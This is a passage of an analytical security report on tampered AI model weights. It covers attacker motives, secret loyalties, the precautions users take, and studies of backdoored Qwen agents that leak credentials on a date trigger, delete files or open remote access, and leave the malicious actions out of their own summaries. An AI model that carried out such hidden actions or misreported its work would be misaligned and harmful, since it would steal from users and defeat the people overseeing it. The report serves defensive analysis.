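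Similarly, a fraudulent email that gets past a tampered filter stays in somebody's inbox, but it doesn't prove tampering, because ordinary filters miss some fraud too. A politically slanted or false chat answer may leave no trace beyond the answer itself. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias fairly easy to detect with standard tests, which is probably right when the bias is always present. A bias that appears only with a trigger would be much harder to catch, and a backdoor whose trigger hasn't occurred yet has done nothing that anyone could notice.

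Someone also has to connect the trace with the weights. If an agent sends a file to a stranger, investigators will probably suspect malware, a stolen password or hidden instructions in a document the agent had read. Hidden instructions can leave the same log entry as a backdoor. Investigators could tell the two apart by giving the same input to a clean copy of the model and checking whether it also sends the file, but only if they had kept the input and knew exactly which weights the agent was running.

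The same arithmetic works for incidents. If each tampering attack has a chance c of becoming a public, correctly diagnosed case, then having no confirmed cases makes more than about 3/c attacks unlikely. If c were 5% for attacks that openly steal data and 0.1% for quiet ones that only worsen code or answers (both invented values), more than about 60 attacks of the first kind or 3,000 of the second would be unlikely. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread theft from users by tampered agents, but very poor evidence about subtler tampering.

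## Which attackers would choose to tamper with weights

A person who can backdoor a model can usually also hide a program in its files, rewrite its chat template or use a stolen password. For most purposes those attacks are easier and work at least as well. Tampering with weights makes sense only if it gives attackers something they want that the easier attacks don't.

### The sceptical papers

Some security researchers doubted that real attackers would bother with sophisticated attacks on models. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied attacks on the inputs of machine learning systems. Researchers often design such attacks by computing gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the model's output. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident in which an attacker had computed gradients.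 They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers take whichever route to a goal requires the least money and time, including their own time. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector in as few attempts as possible, the winning team needed 320 attempts but was the last to finish, while the third-placed team needed 608 and finished first. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. Their evidence is about attacks on a model's inputs, not its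 weights, so only the economic argument applies to weight tampering.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris put the chance of a poisoning or backdoor attack on an average company close to zero, because anyone with enough access to carry it out has simpler ways to do the same harm. For example, an intruder in a hospital's network could alter a scan so that an AI system misses a cancer, but could more easily change the patient's record.

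They also reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks on AI systems, mostly from MITRE's catalogue. They judged that four of these wouldn't have given a real attacker what they wanted. The clearest crime of the eight was a $77 million fraud against a Chinese government tax office. The fraudsters fooled its facial recognition with stolen photos and deepfakes, without altering the model.

The near-zero probability is the researchers' own judgement, so it isn't independent evidence that attacks are rare. Although theirs is one of the main sceptical papers, they make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, which include some of the cases that matter most here. They call it a realistic threat that a hacker might compromise a model supplier to influence its customers unnoticed.

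Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who build AI systems which parts of those systems outsiders could access. Only 4.7% let outsiders both access the training data and send the model inputs, as the usual backdoor experiment assumes. But 48.1% took somebody else's model and trained it further, and an attacker who supplies that model doesn't need access to the victim's data. The sample came from personal contacts and social media, and many of the models may have come from well-known publishers. Still, the survey suggests that attackers have many more opportunities to supply a tampered model than to poison training data.

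These arguments predate AI agents that can edit weights cheaply. Raff and colleagues first circulated their paper in 2023, the same year as Grosse's survey. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar and colleagues had agents plant backdoors for tens of dollars, without internet access to look up published methods. AISLE backdoored five models of different designs so that they would insert malicious code into particular software projects, and describes the work as alarmingly simple.

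The argument that attackers lack the money or skill is therefore no longer convincing. But the sceptics' main argument is about relative cost, and AI has also made the competing attacks more profitable. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), language models searched half a million Enron emails for $60 to $100 and found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a traditional tool. They also found an affair that a blackmailer could have used. A criminal could use a capable AI agent to edit weights, but could also use it to read everything that ordinary malware steals.

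### A thief with 1,000 downloads

Carlini and colleagues use a simple formula for an attacker who only wants money:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of preparing the attack

Suppose a thief uploads a model and 1,000 different people download it. The thief can include a malicious loader, a script that steals passwords when somebody runs it. If 20% of the users run it and security software fails to stop it on half of those machines, the number of victims is

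1,000 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 100

Alternatively, the thief can backdoor the weights so that the model sends private data to an outside address. This can only work for people who connect the model to tools. If 2% do so, half of those meet the trigger and half of the resulting tool calls go through, the number of victims is

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 5

All these percentages are invented, so it is worth checking how far the result depends on them.

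| Change to the assumptions | Loader victims | Backdoor victims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 |
| The trigger always occurs | 100 | 10 |
| The trigger always occurs and every tool call goes through | 100 | 20 |
| Security software stops 95% of loaders | 10 | 5 |
| Only 1% of users run the loader | 5 | 5 |

Even a perfect backdoor reaches only a fifth as many people as the loader, because so few users give the model tools. This estimate depends most on the assumed shares of users who run unfamiliar scripts and who give the model tools. The second share is likely to grow as more people use agents.

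The cost of the edit hardly affects which attack a thief would choose. If each victim is worth $50, the loader brings in $5,000 and the backdoor $250. Making the backdoor free instead of $30 would add only $30 to the thief's profit. For the backdoor to match the loader, each of its victims would have to be worth about $1,000.

Some victims might be worth that much, such as a company whose agent can make payments. The comparison changes if the thief cares only about the 20 people who connect the model to tools. If those 20 run loaders as often as everyone else, the loader works against two of them and the backdoor works against five. But the loader gives the thief everything on those two machines, usually within minutes.

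Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of likely attackers because ransomware and data theft pay better for less work. They do describe one way to make money from a corrupted model. If investment funds relied on the model for advice, a criminal could bias it towards certain shares and buy them in advance. But the criminal couldn't be sure the funds would follow the advice, would have to time the purchases, and might attract regulators' attention.

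Fraud filters seem a better target for criminals, because criminals write the messages these filters check and can include the trigger in every one. They would still have to get a bank to install the altered filter, and rewording the messages until one gets through may be easier.

### Spies, saboteurs and propagandists

A thief wants to be paid soon, whereas a spy may want to read a target's secrets for years. Stolen passwords and malware already make that possible, but altered weights give the spy a way in that malware scanners don't recognise and that returns if the victim wipes the computer and reinstalls the same model. Such access is most useful against an organisation that checks its software carefully, keeps the same model for a long time and lets it handle confidential files.

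The spy also has to choose a trigger. Banerjee, in an essay that predates his report with Aarne, describes a trade-off between how many targets a backdoor reaches and how well it stays hidden. A model that writes insecure code for every American project would affect a huge number of organisations, but he thinks testers would quite plausibly notice the backdoor before release. A backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase is easier to hide, but it affects only projects that contain the phrase. He suggests that spies could plant the phrase in projects they have already broken into.

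A backdoor in a coding model is less valuable to spies who can edit the project, since they could insert the security hole themselves. It still gives them deniability, because the hole appears in code that the company's own AI tool wrote and its own employee approved. The model may also write a similar hole after somebody fixes the first one.

Saboteurs want something to fail at a time or place they choose. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking on the battlefield, then fails to attack. Malware or radio jamming might also disable the drone, but its owners would be more likely to identify those as attacks than a failure to recognise one target, which looks like an ordinary model error.

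Simply making a model less capable is a less attractive form of sabotage. Ordinary benchmarks would often show the decline, and Banerjee and Aarne also think anyone is unlikely to invest much in it until AI matters more to weapons and infrastructure. They consider terrorist groups moderately likely to try some kind of tampering, but less likely than states to succeed, because their limited skills would restrict them to crude methods such as poisoning public data.

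Propagandists need an audience, and they can publish text without altering any model. Russia's Pravda network has published millions of articles on about 150 websites designed to attract AI companies' web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed how models behave. He cites a preliminary study in which only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. In that study, the few references to Pravda sites were almost all in answers to narrow questions that few reliable sources covered.

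Altering a model would give a propagandist more control over its answers, but would affect only the people who use that copy. An unknown uploader has few users, and a political slant that appears in every answer is easy to notice. Tampering would therefore appeal mainly to a propagandist who already controls a popular model.

### Insiders, publishers and governments

Customers will use whatever model an AI company releases, so an employee who tampers with the weights doesn't have to persuade strangers to install anything. This makes tampering practical, but many insiders have no reason to choose it. An angry employee can disrupt training, as the ByteDance intern is alleged to have done, or delete files. One who wants money could try to sell a copy of the weights. A backdoor is more useful to an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, or to an executive who wants hidden influence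 over what the model does for its users.

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers because the threat of prison deters some of them. They particularly worry about executives, who can override security rules and explain unusual access as a business need. Engineers who train the models attract less attention and work with the weights directly.

The two authors consider direct changes to weights a lower priority than poisoned training data, because a developer can compare the model with its earlier checkpoints. But their examples are crude, such as setting many weights to zero or adding random noise. Tanveer's edit of fewer than 6,000 weights barely changed the model's ordinary predictions, so a developer who watched only for a drop in performance could miss it. The two authors are more concerned that someone could train a poisoned model separately and swap it for the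 real one. Regularly checking the model against a trusted hash would catch both the swap and the small edit, provided the attacker can't also change the hash.

A publisher that runs its model as an online service has little need to alter the weights to spy on or influence its users, because it can read their conversations and change the model's hidden instructions at any time. It loses those powers when people download the model and run it offline. Unless it also supplies the software they use, the weights are then its main remaining way to influence them. The publisher of a downloadable model therefore has a stronger technical reason to tamper with the weights.

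A model's publisher also has a strong commercial reason not to tamper with the weights. If researchers find a backdoor, the publisher can't claim that a stranger altered the file when its own signature proves otherwise. It could still blame an employee or an intruder, but customers might not care about the difference.

A government may be more willing than a model's publisher to risk tampering. It can order or pay the publisher to tamper, or recruit an insider, and users around the world will then install the altered model voluntarily. The government can also deny the tampering. The argument over DeepSeek's insecure code shows how hard it is to tell deliberate tampering from a side effect of training.

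That deniability may not last. Although a publisher can quietly replace a model it hosts, it can't recall every downloaded copy. Researchers in 2030 will be able to test a file from 2026 with methods that didn't exist when the government approved the plan. The government has to weigh a few years of useful access against leaving its rivals with permanent evidence of the tampering.

Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers because they have the motive, the resources and a record of similar operations, although they risk retaliation if caught. The ranking is based on reasoning rather than a count of incidents. Their report is mainly about threats to the most advanced American models, so it has less on governments that pressure publishers in their own countries.

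### Secret loyalties

An ordinary backdoor links a trigger to an action the attacker chose in advance. A patient attacker might prefer a model that can identify whom it is meant to serve and choose when to act. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, calls this a secret loyalty. The model advances the interests of a particular party, the principal, without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a government, an executive or some other powerful actor.

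According to the paper, it is already possible to train experimental versions into open-weight models without auditors being able to detect them just by questioning the models. The paper also mentions a widely used model that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This was xAI's Grok 4, which looked up Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI said this was unintended, so the case shows what such favouritism might look like, but not that anyone planned it.

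*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) sets three conditions for a secretly loyal model to cause a catastrophe. The attacker must be able to train in the intended loyalty without causing obvious misbehaviour elsewhere, the model must be able to hide that loyalty, and it must have enough capability and access to do something important for its principal. Banerjee thinks the first condition is met or nearly met, and is least sure about the second.

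Banerjee expects the third condition to be met once AI can do AI research by itself, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. An attacker might therefore wait until then to act. This is why he worries most about governments and the leaders of AI companies, who are likely to have the access and the patience.

Banerjee also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model develops aims that nobody intended. He gives five reasons:

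- Defenders can try the attacker's method themselves and learn what traces it leaves. He admits that this may not work.
- The attacker will probably ask an AI system to do the training, so a company can monitor what its staff ask such systems to do.
- One attacker is unlikely to corrupt every company's models, so models from different companies can check each other's work.
- A company that catches the attacker can remove them and train again. An unintended fault may simply come back.
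- There are few plausible principals. He estimates about 25 high-priority ones, and 500 to 2,000 more if every insider with access counts, so auditors can test for loyalty to each.

These are good arguments about a large AI company, but some are weaker for models on a public hub. A tamperer working at home with a downloaded agent leaves no chat logs for the company to read, and an uploader banned from Hugging Face can open another account. Comparing models from different publishers should still help, but comparing two quantized copies of the same model might not, because both would inherit a backdoor in the original. A list of likely principals also doesn't help against a simple backdoor that works for anyone who knows the trigger.

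Banerjee compares weight tampering to misalignment, so his argument doesn't show that altered weights are easier to deal with than malware or stolen passwords. He also doubts that AI companies currently have the monitoring his argument depends on. He aims to make tampering difficult and risky enough that a rational attacker decides against it. An executive may be easier to deter this way than a foreign intelligence service.

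### Stuxnet and XZ Utils

There is no confirmed case of a government altering a model's weights, but governments are believed to have carried out other sabotage that took similar patience. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Banerjee describes it subtly changing how the machines ran while showing operators normal readings. It spread to many other computers but did damage only where it found the control equipment it was designed for. A backdoored model could work similarly, with a narrow trigger and failures that look like ordinary faults.

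Banerjee's other example is Operation Merlin, in which the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. This is closer to publishing a tampered model, because the plan relied on Iran choosing to use the designs.

The XZ Utils backdoor shows how long an attacker may spend gaining trust. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent most of two years becoming a trusted contributor, and in early 2024 added code that would have given the holder of a secret key control of many servers. The backdoor slowed down logins, and Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it within weeks while investigating the delays. An attacker who altered model weights instead would not have caused those delays, but would still have needed a long time to win trust.

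Stuxnet and the XZ backdoor both used ordinary code. Neither targeted an AI model, so they don't prove that the attackers would have rejected tampering with weights. But code gave the attackers advantages that a learned backdoor lacks. Stuxnet's developers could specify exactly what it would do to the equipment. Only the holder of the secret key could use the XZ backdoor, even after other people knew it was there. Altered weights are less predictable, and anyone who discovers a simple trigger phrase can use the backdoor. Lelle's adapter even responded to phrases that were similar to its trigger.

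A patient attacker would therefore have most reason to tamper with weights when the target inspects its code but trusts its model, or when the damage must look like the model's bad judgement. Banerjee points out that the most successful sabotage stays secret, but this is as true of backdoors in ordinary code as of altered weights, so we can't infer from it which method patient attackers prefer.

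## Which users are exposed after ordinary precautions

An attacker with a good reason to alter a model's weights still has to get past its users' precautions. Careful users insist on a file format that can't run code, a fixed version with a recorded hash, a signed release from a known publisher, and sometimes a machine with no internet access.

### What each precaution stops

A safe format such as safetensors stops a model file from running a program when somebody opens it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance from New Zealand's NCSC that the security agencies of eight countries endorse, says such formats rarely have significant downsides. Users can't always get a model in such a format, though. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found over 500 popular models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel that came only as pickle files.

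A safe format also doesn't protect users from malicious code in the Python files that some models need. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 most-liked large text models on Hugging Face require users to run the publisher's own code. The paper also cites research on developers' discussions, in which many users wrongly believed that the trust_remote_code setting only lets the library read a description of the model.

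A user fixes the version by recording the hash of a copy that has passed their tests and refusing any other. This protects against a later replacement, whoever makes it. Mir2k added its harmful chat templates only after uploading its models, so anyone who had fixed the first version would not have received them. LiteLLM's ready-made server image escaped the March attack for the same reason.

The drawback of locking the weights to one version is that any faults in that version remain, including a backdoor. Locking the software as well would preserve known flaws, such as the one in Transformers, so it makes sense to lock the weights but keep updating the programs that load them.

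A signature from a known publisher rules out lookalike accounts and copies that a stranger has altered. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, write that publishers rarely sign models and that hash checks are rarely enforced. They work for a company that sells AI security, but few people in the trade would disagree. The NCSC guidance acknowledges, however, that a signature doesn't cover changes made before publication.

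Cutting the machine off from the internet stops malware from sending out what it steals. It would also have blocked attacks using the Transformers flaw, because they worked by downloading the attacker's code. But a model with altered weights can still approve a fraudulent message offline, or write an insecure program that somebody later installs elsewhere.

Here is how the four precautions would have done against some of the attacks of 2026, and against a backdoor from the publisher.

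| Attack | Safe format | Fixed version | Signed release from a known publisher | No internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model | Stops it | No help | Stops it | Blocks the attacker's connection |
| privacy-filter script | No help | No help | Stops it | Blocks the theft |
| Mir2k models | Safetensors would reject the file | Stops it for early downloaders | Stops it | Blocks the theft |
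| LiteLLM, October | No help | Stops it for existing users | No help, because the signature was valid | Impractical, because LiteLLM connects to online models |
| Publisher's own backdoor | No help | Helps only if the backdoor comes in a later version | No help | Stops leaks, but not bad answers |

Someone who takes all four precautions is safe from most code-execution attacks and most third-party tampering. The main exception is an attack by an intruder who controls the publisher's release system, as in the October attack on LiteLLM. The precautions do almost nothing to prevent tampering by the publisher itself, or by an employee who alters the weights before the company signs them. Many users can't take all four precautions because no known publisher has signed the copy they want.

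### How far one altered model could spread

A small share of models accounts for nearly all downloads. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) calculated that the 200 most popular models, 0.01% of the total, had 49.6% of all downloads. A later Hugging Face report, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 covers in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), found that 1.5% of repositories, about 44,000 out of nearly three million, had 99.2% of downloads.

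The summer report also found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while the spring report put the share at about half. A model's lifetime downloads can't fall, so the two reports must be based on different counting methods. Either way, a stranger who uploads a tampered model will probably reach very few people, while someone who can alter one of the top 200 models could reach a vast number.

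Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models had over 3 billion downloads in six months. *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026) gives Hugging Face's count for 2026 as 2.045 billion. Alibaba's figure may include downloads from other websites. Even the lower figure is nearly five times Google's 418 million. None of these figures counts users, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly.

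People also publish derivatives of popular models, including fine-tuned versions, adapters and quantized copies. Qwen had over 170,000 derivatives by the end of November, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Hugging Face's spring report had counted about 113,000. Constellation Research quotes growth of 180 to 210 derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year, which roughly fits both totals.

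Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, but the total depends heavily on what counts as one. Hugging Face's spring figure rises above 200,000 if it includes every model tagged "Qwen", whereas *The ATOM Report* (2026) leaves out GGUF re-uploads and anything with five downloads or fewer. It also relies on uploaders to name the parent model. None of these counts include private versions inside companies, which may matter more than most of the public ones.

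One bad file could affect only a fraction of the 170,000 models derived from Qwen, because Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, which average about 370 derivatives each. Suppose a backdoor survived in 30% of those derivatives, an invented figure, and that 14.4% of the affected ones had at least 200 downloads, as on the hub as a whole. One altered model would then reach about 16 derivatives with at least that many downloads. A popular Qwen model would have far more derivatives than average, and its direct users would also be at risk.

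A single change could also spread widely through the companies that convert models. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train copies, is the third-largest source of derivatives, according to Hugging Face as quoted by Constellation Research. There is no sign that anyone has tampered with Unsloth's files, but if someone did, the victims would think they were running Qwen or Llama. According to Hugging Face's spring report, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

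Most models are popular only briefly. The same report gives an average of about six weeks of active interest after release, so many users would move on before a rare trigger occurred. But products built on a model tend to last longer, and nobody can recall the copies already in use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When GPT-4o began flattering users and encouraging self-harm in April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

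### Whether a backdoor survives further training

How much a derivative model inherits depends on how it was made. An adapter leaves the base weights unchanged, so any backdoor in them remains, though the adapter might suppress its effects. Full fine-tuning changes the base weights and could weaken or erase a backdoor.

Evidence is mixed on whether further training or compression removes tampering. In 2017, Gu and colleagues retrained part of their backdoored US road-sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, and the backdoor could still cause an average 25% drop in accuracy when the trigger sticker was present. The backdoors in Anthropic's study survived several kinds of safety training. But quantization destroyed most of the edits in *TrojanMaxxing*, and the NCSC guidance recommends fine-tuning, pruning (removing some of the weights) and compression because they can reduce some kinds of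 poisoning, though they often make the model perform worse.

These results don't really conflict. Backdoors that an attacker trains in thoroughly seem to be more durable than small edits that depend on exact weight values. An attacker who expects people to fine-tune the model can also test the backdoor against fine-tuning before releasing it. But we can't tell from the studies what share of a popular model's ordinary derivatives would inherit a backdoor, and we would need that figure to estimate the damage. A company that fine-tunes a suspect model shouldn't assume that doing so removes any backdoor.

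### What official guidance and OWASP put first

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published the eight-nation guidance in October 2025. Agencies from the other seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, signed a revised version in March 2026. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), the main addition was advice to quarantine and test outside data before using it.

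The guidance doesn't rank the threats but advises organisations to set priorities from their own risk assessments. This is reasonable, but not much help to a small firm that has never done one. The closest thing to a rule is its advice to prioritise suppliers responsible for critical security functions. By that rule, a bank should examine its fraud filter before its office chatbot.

The guidance recommends checking each model on arrival and monitoring it afterwards. It also advises organisations to use safe formats and reputable sources, and to keep a register of versions they have tested and approved. It describes model poisoning, including backdoors, as hard to detect before testing. It gives case studies of poisoned data and malicious model files, but none of model poisoning.

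OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of software risks many companies use as checklists, splits tampered weights between two categories. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), Supply Chain is now fourth and covers misplaced trust in model files, while Data and Model Poisoning is fifth and covers malicious fine-tuning. A backdoored adapter from a stranger belongs in both. The categories already overlapped in the 2025 list, where OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* referred readers to the poisoning entry for ways to detect tampering.

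Both categories fell one place in the 2026 list. This is weak evidence about weights in particular, because the supply chain category also includes ordinary malicious software. The ranking is based three-quarters on a vote of practitioners and one-quarter on data on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. Those databases mostly record software flaws, so a successful backdoor in a model would be unlikely to appear there.

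OWASP's treatment of the data is also a reason for some caution. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads, came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the gap to good defences. That may be right, but one could say the same of any threat that experts fear and that is missing from the incident record.

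### The users most exposed

Nobody has measured how often different groups receive altered weights, so any ranking is a judgement. This one starts with the users most likely to receive a tampered model despite ordinary precautions. Ranking them by possible damage would almost reverse the order.

| Users | Chance of receiving altered weights | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People running converted or "uncensored" community copies | Highest | Usually small |
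| 2. Firms adopting unknown fine-tunes or adapters | High | Moderate to large |
| 3. Firms fine-tuning on private data | Moderate | Large if secrets leak |
| 4. Operators of content-moderation models | Low to moderate | Moderate, but easy to trigger |
| 5. Coding teams with local models | Low to moderate | Large |
| 6. Governments and armed forces | Low | Very large |
| 7. AI laboratories building on earlier models | Low | Very large |

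People who run community copies are the most exposed because they usually can't check for a known publisher's signature. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models have had their safeguards removed by fine-tuning, and the original makers don't publish or sign those versions. Comparing an uncensored model with the original doesn't help much either, because the two are supposed to behave differently. SC Media warns that individuals' copies are a common source of supply chain compromise, even when they have good ratings. Still, most of these people only chat with the model, and an attacker gains little by giving a hobbyist a wrong answer.

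Firms that adopt an unknown fine-tune or adapter have the same problem and more to lose. Some could avoid it by labeling a few hundred examples of their own and training an adapter on a signed base model. Lelle's accurate clean adapter needed only 546 training examples.

#### Firms that fine-tune on private data

Li and colleagues demonstrated an attack that can steal a company's secrets even if the company trains a downloaded model on a machine with no internet connection. The malicious part is the Python code that comes with the model. During training, the code looks for strings such as passwords and access keys and makes the model memorise them. Once the company puts the finished model online, the attacker extracts the secrets by querying the model.

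The main tests used a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The attack recovered over 98% of the secrets exactly, and the model did its normal work as well as before. The attacker could also tell real secrets from ones the model had made up. The attack worked even when the company trained the model with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much the model learns from any one example.

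This is a code-execution attack by the definition used so far, because the downloaded weights can be clean and the company's own training puts the secrets into them. The attacker also needs access to the finished model, so a company that keeps it for internal use is much safer than one that offers it to customers. The company could stop the attack by choosing a model that standard software can load without extra code, or by removing passwords and keys from the training data, which is good practice anyway.

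Other researchers have altered a model's weights so that it tends to memorise the private text it later trains on. Li and colleagues argue that these attacks work on natural language but not on random strings such as keys. The private text has to follow an opening phrase that the attacker expected, and the tendency to memorise has to survive fine-tuning. A hospital that trains on patients' notes therefore has more reason to worry about this version than a company that has left a few passwords in its files.

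#### Filters, coding models and governments

Operators of content-moderation models can often use a signed filter from a large company, which leaves mainly the risk that the publisher tampered with it. They are more exposed than coding teams because an attacker can easily send a filter the trigger, and isolation doesn't prevent that. Small models, in which researchers have planted most of the backdoors that take few resources to plant, are also widely used. Models with under a billion weights account for 83% of downloads where the size is known, 华尔街见闻 reports, though many of those downloads come from automated systems.

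Coding teams usually have extra protection because somebody reviews and tests the code before it goes into use, although a subtle security hole may still get through. A coding model that can run commands by itself is more dangerous.

Governments and armed forces can take every precaution, including using machines that never touch the internet, but they still have to trust the model's publisher, which may be in a rival country. Buying from a domestic company doesn't necessarily solve this. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized, converted or adapted versions of Chinese ones. That isn't evidence that the Chinese originals are tampered with, but a ministry that wants to avoid a particular country's models has to trace the whole ancestry of any model it buys as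 well as checking who sells it.

AI laboratories are the least exposed because they make most of their own weights and have the staff to inspect them. Their remaining risk is that an insider or intruder alters an earlier model that they then build on. A laboratory might start a new model from an old checkpoint, or use an older model to write its training data and code. If a hidden behaviour carried over, it would reach every customer of the new model, and the model's signature would still be valid. The precautions for downloaded models don't address this, so laboratories need controls on who can change their checkpoints.

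This ranking excludes people who use a model through a website or an online service. They don't download anything, so malicious model files can't infect their computers. But they have no hash to check, can't pin the version themselves, and may not notice if the provider replaces the model, so they depend entirely on the provider's honesty and security. The NCSC guidance suggests customers write audit rights into contracts, which a large company may be able to negotiate but an ordinary subscriber can't.

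## What changes when the model acts as an autonomous agent

Someone who gets a malicious answer from a chat model still has to paste the command into a terminal, send the money or believe the false claim, and they may notice something odd before they do. An agent removes that chance because the program around the model, often called a harness, carries out the model's tool calls (requests to run a command, change a file or contact a server), usually with the same permissions as the user.

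Letting a model act as an autonomous agent removes much of the difference between altered weights and malicious code. If the weights in a safetensors file make an agent download and run malware, the user ends up with the same infection as if they had opened a malicious pickle file.

Tanveer points out that a correctly formatted request isn't yet an action, because the harness may reject it or lack permission to carry it out. *SilentCall* describes how this protection can weaken. Users check each call at first, but once they get used to seeing correct ones, they switch to automatic approval and read only the agent's summary of its work.

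Filtering is also harder. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that filtering the input and output is enough for a simple chat model, but an agent can do harm through a series of actions that are each allowed. For example, an agent's job often includes reading configuration files and uploading files, but it can steal data by combining the two.

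### Models trained to leak credentials

In *SilentCall* (September 2026), a team at the company Armada trained Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights to do software tasks by issuing commands. When the system date was in 2026, the models also tried to send the user's credentials to outside storage. The storage didn't exist and the team never used a real system, so the results measure how often the models attempted the theft.

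The team tested six poisoned versions on 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without it. The poisoned versions made the malicious call 99.6% to 99.9% of the time with the trigger and at most 0.6% of the time without it. An agent's own account is poor evidence of what it did, because the poisoned versions' replies never mentioned the upload in these tests. The original models mentioned it in over 90% of replies when the same upload appeared in their history.

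A date is also a convenient trigger for the attacker, because everyone who keeps the model long enough will reach it without anyone having to send them anything.

This backdoor needed more poisoned examples than the ones in simple filters. Across 161 training runs on the smaller model, it never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common at about 1,000. Lelle's filter adapter needed only 25. The models and tasks were different, but the gap suggests that a hidden action is harder to teach a model than a wrong label. Producing the extra examples is a small obstacle, since the team had language models write the training conversations. Mixing in more clean data didn't prevent the backdoor.

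Across 18 benchmarks, the poisoned models with 8 billion weights scored within 0.6 percentage points of the original on average, but those with 4 billion trailed by about six points. A user who compared the smaller model with its original could notice the drop but couldn't infer a backdoor from it, because ordinary fine-tuning can also lower scores. On four safety and factuality benchmarks, the team found no reliable difference between the poisoned models and cleanly fine-tuned ones.

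### Backdoors in coding agents

The trigger can also be in the material an agent works on. In *Kerkoporta* (November 2026), Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues put triggers in file names and file contents that a coding agent would come across during a harmless task. They trained Qwen models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights to respond by deleting the user's working files, leaking the commands run on the machine or opening it to remote control. They counted an attack as successful only if the harness carried out the action and the action worked, which is a stricter measure than the one in *SilentCall*.

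On tasks like those in the training data, the attacks succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. On five public code repositories that the models hadn't seen, the success rate was 33% to 63% with a smaller share of poisoned data and 84% to 95% with a larger one. The best result in these main tests, 96.2%, came from the smaller model after extra training.

The team also compared three harnesses (Claude Code, Codex and Pi) in separate trials. It had used only Claude Code to produce the poisoned training examples.

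| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 97% | 74% | 37% |
| 9 billion weights | 91% | 77% | 63% |

An attacker who publishes a model can't choose which harness its users run it in, so the lower figures matter as much as the headline figure. The team also made backdoors that worked in Claude Code but never in Pi. A company that audits a model should therefore test it in the harness it plans to use.

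Syros and colleagues conclude that backdooring a coding agent requires a more complex attack than backdooring a chat model. One reason is that a coding agent has to stay competent over many steps, and planting the backdoor made the models worse at coding. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and the larger model's from 54.3% to 47.4%. A second stage of training raised the smaller model's score to 40.9% but left the larger model's at 47.3%, partly because the larger model often ran out of time.

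According to the paper, backdoored models can outperform clean ones, which would give people a reason to choose them. The smaller backdoored model scored 35.6% on a lighter benchmark of terminal tasks, against the original's 31.0%, but the clean originals scored higher on SWE-bench at both sizes.

The backdoored models also noted in their written reasoning that they had seen the trigger. Versions trained without this habit succeeded at most 1% of the time in unfamiliar repositories. A defender could look for such remarks, although the team cites other research in which poisoned models' reasoning looked innocent.

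The claim that agents are harder to backdoor than chat models relies on comparison with earlier studies, because Syros and colleagues didn't attack a chat model by the same method. It is still plausible, since the first stage of their training used one data-centre graphics card and the second used four, while BadSeek took 30 minutes on one card. They expect the difficulty to fall as coding agents improve.

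### Checking each action before it runs

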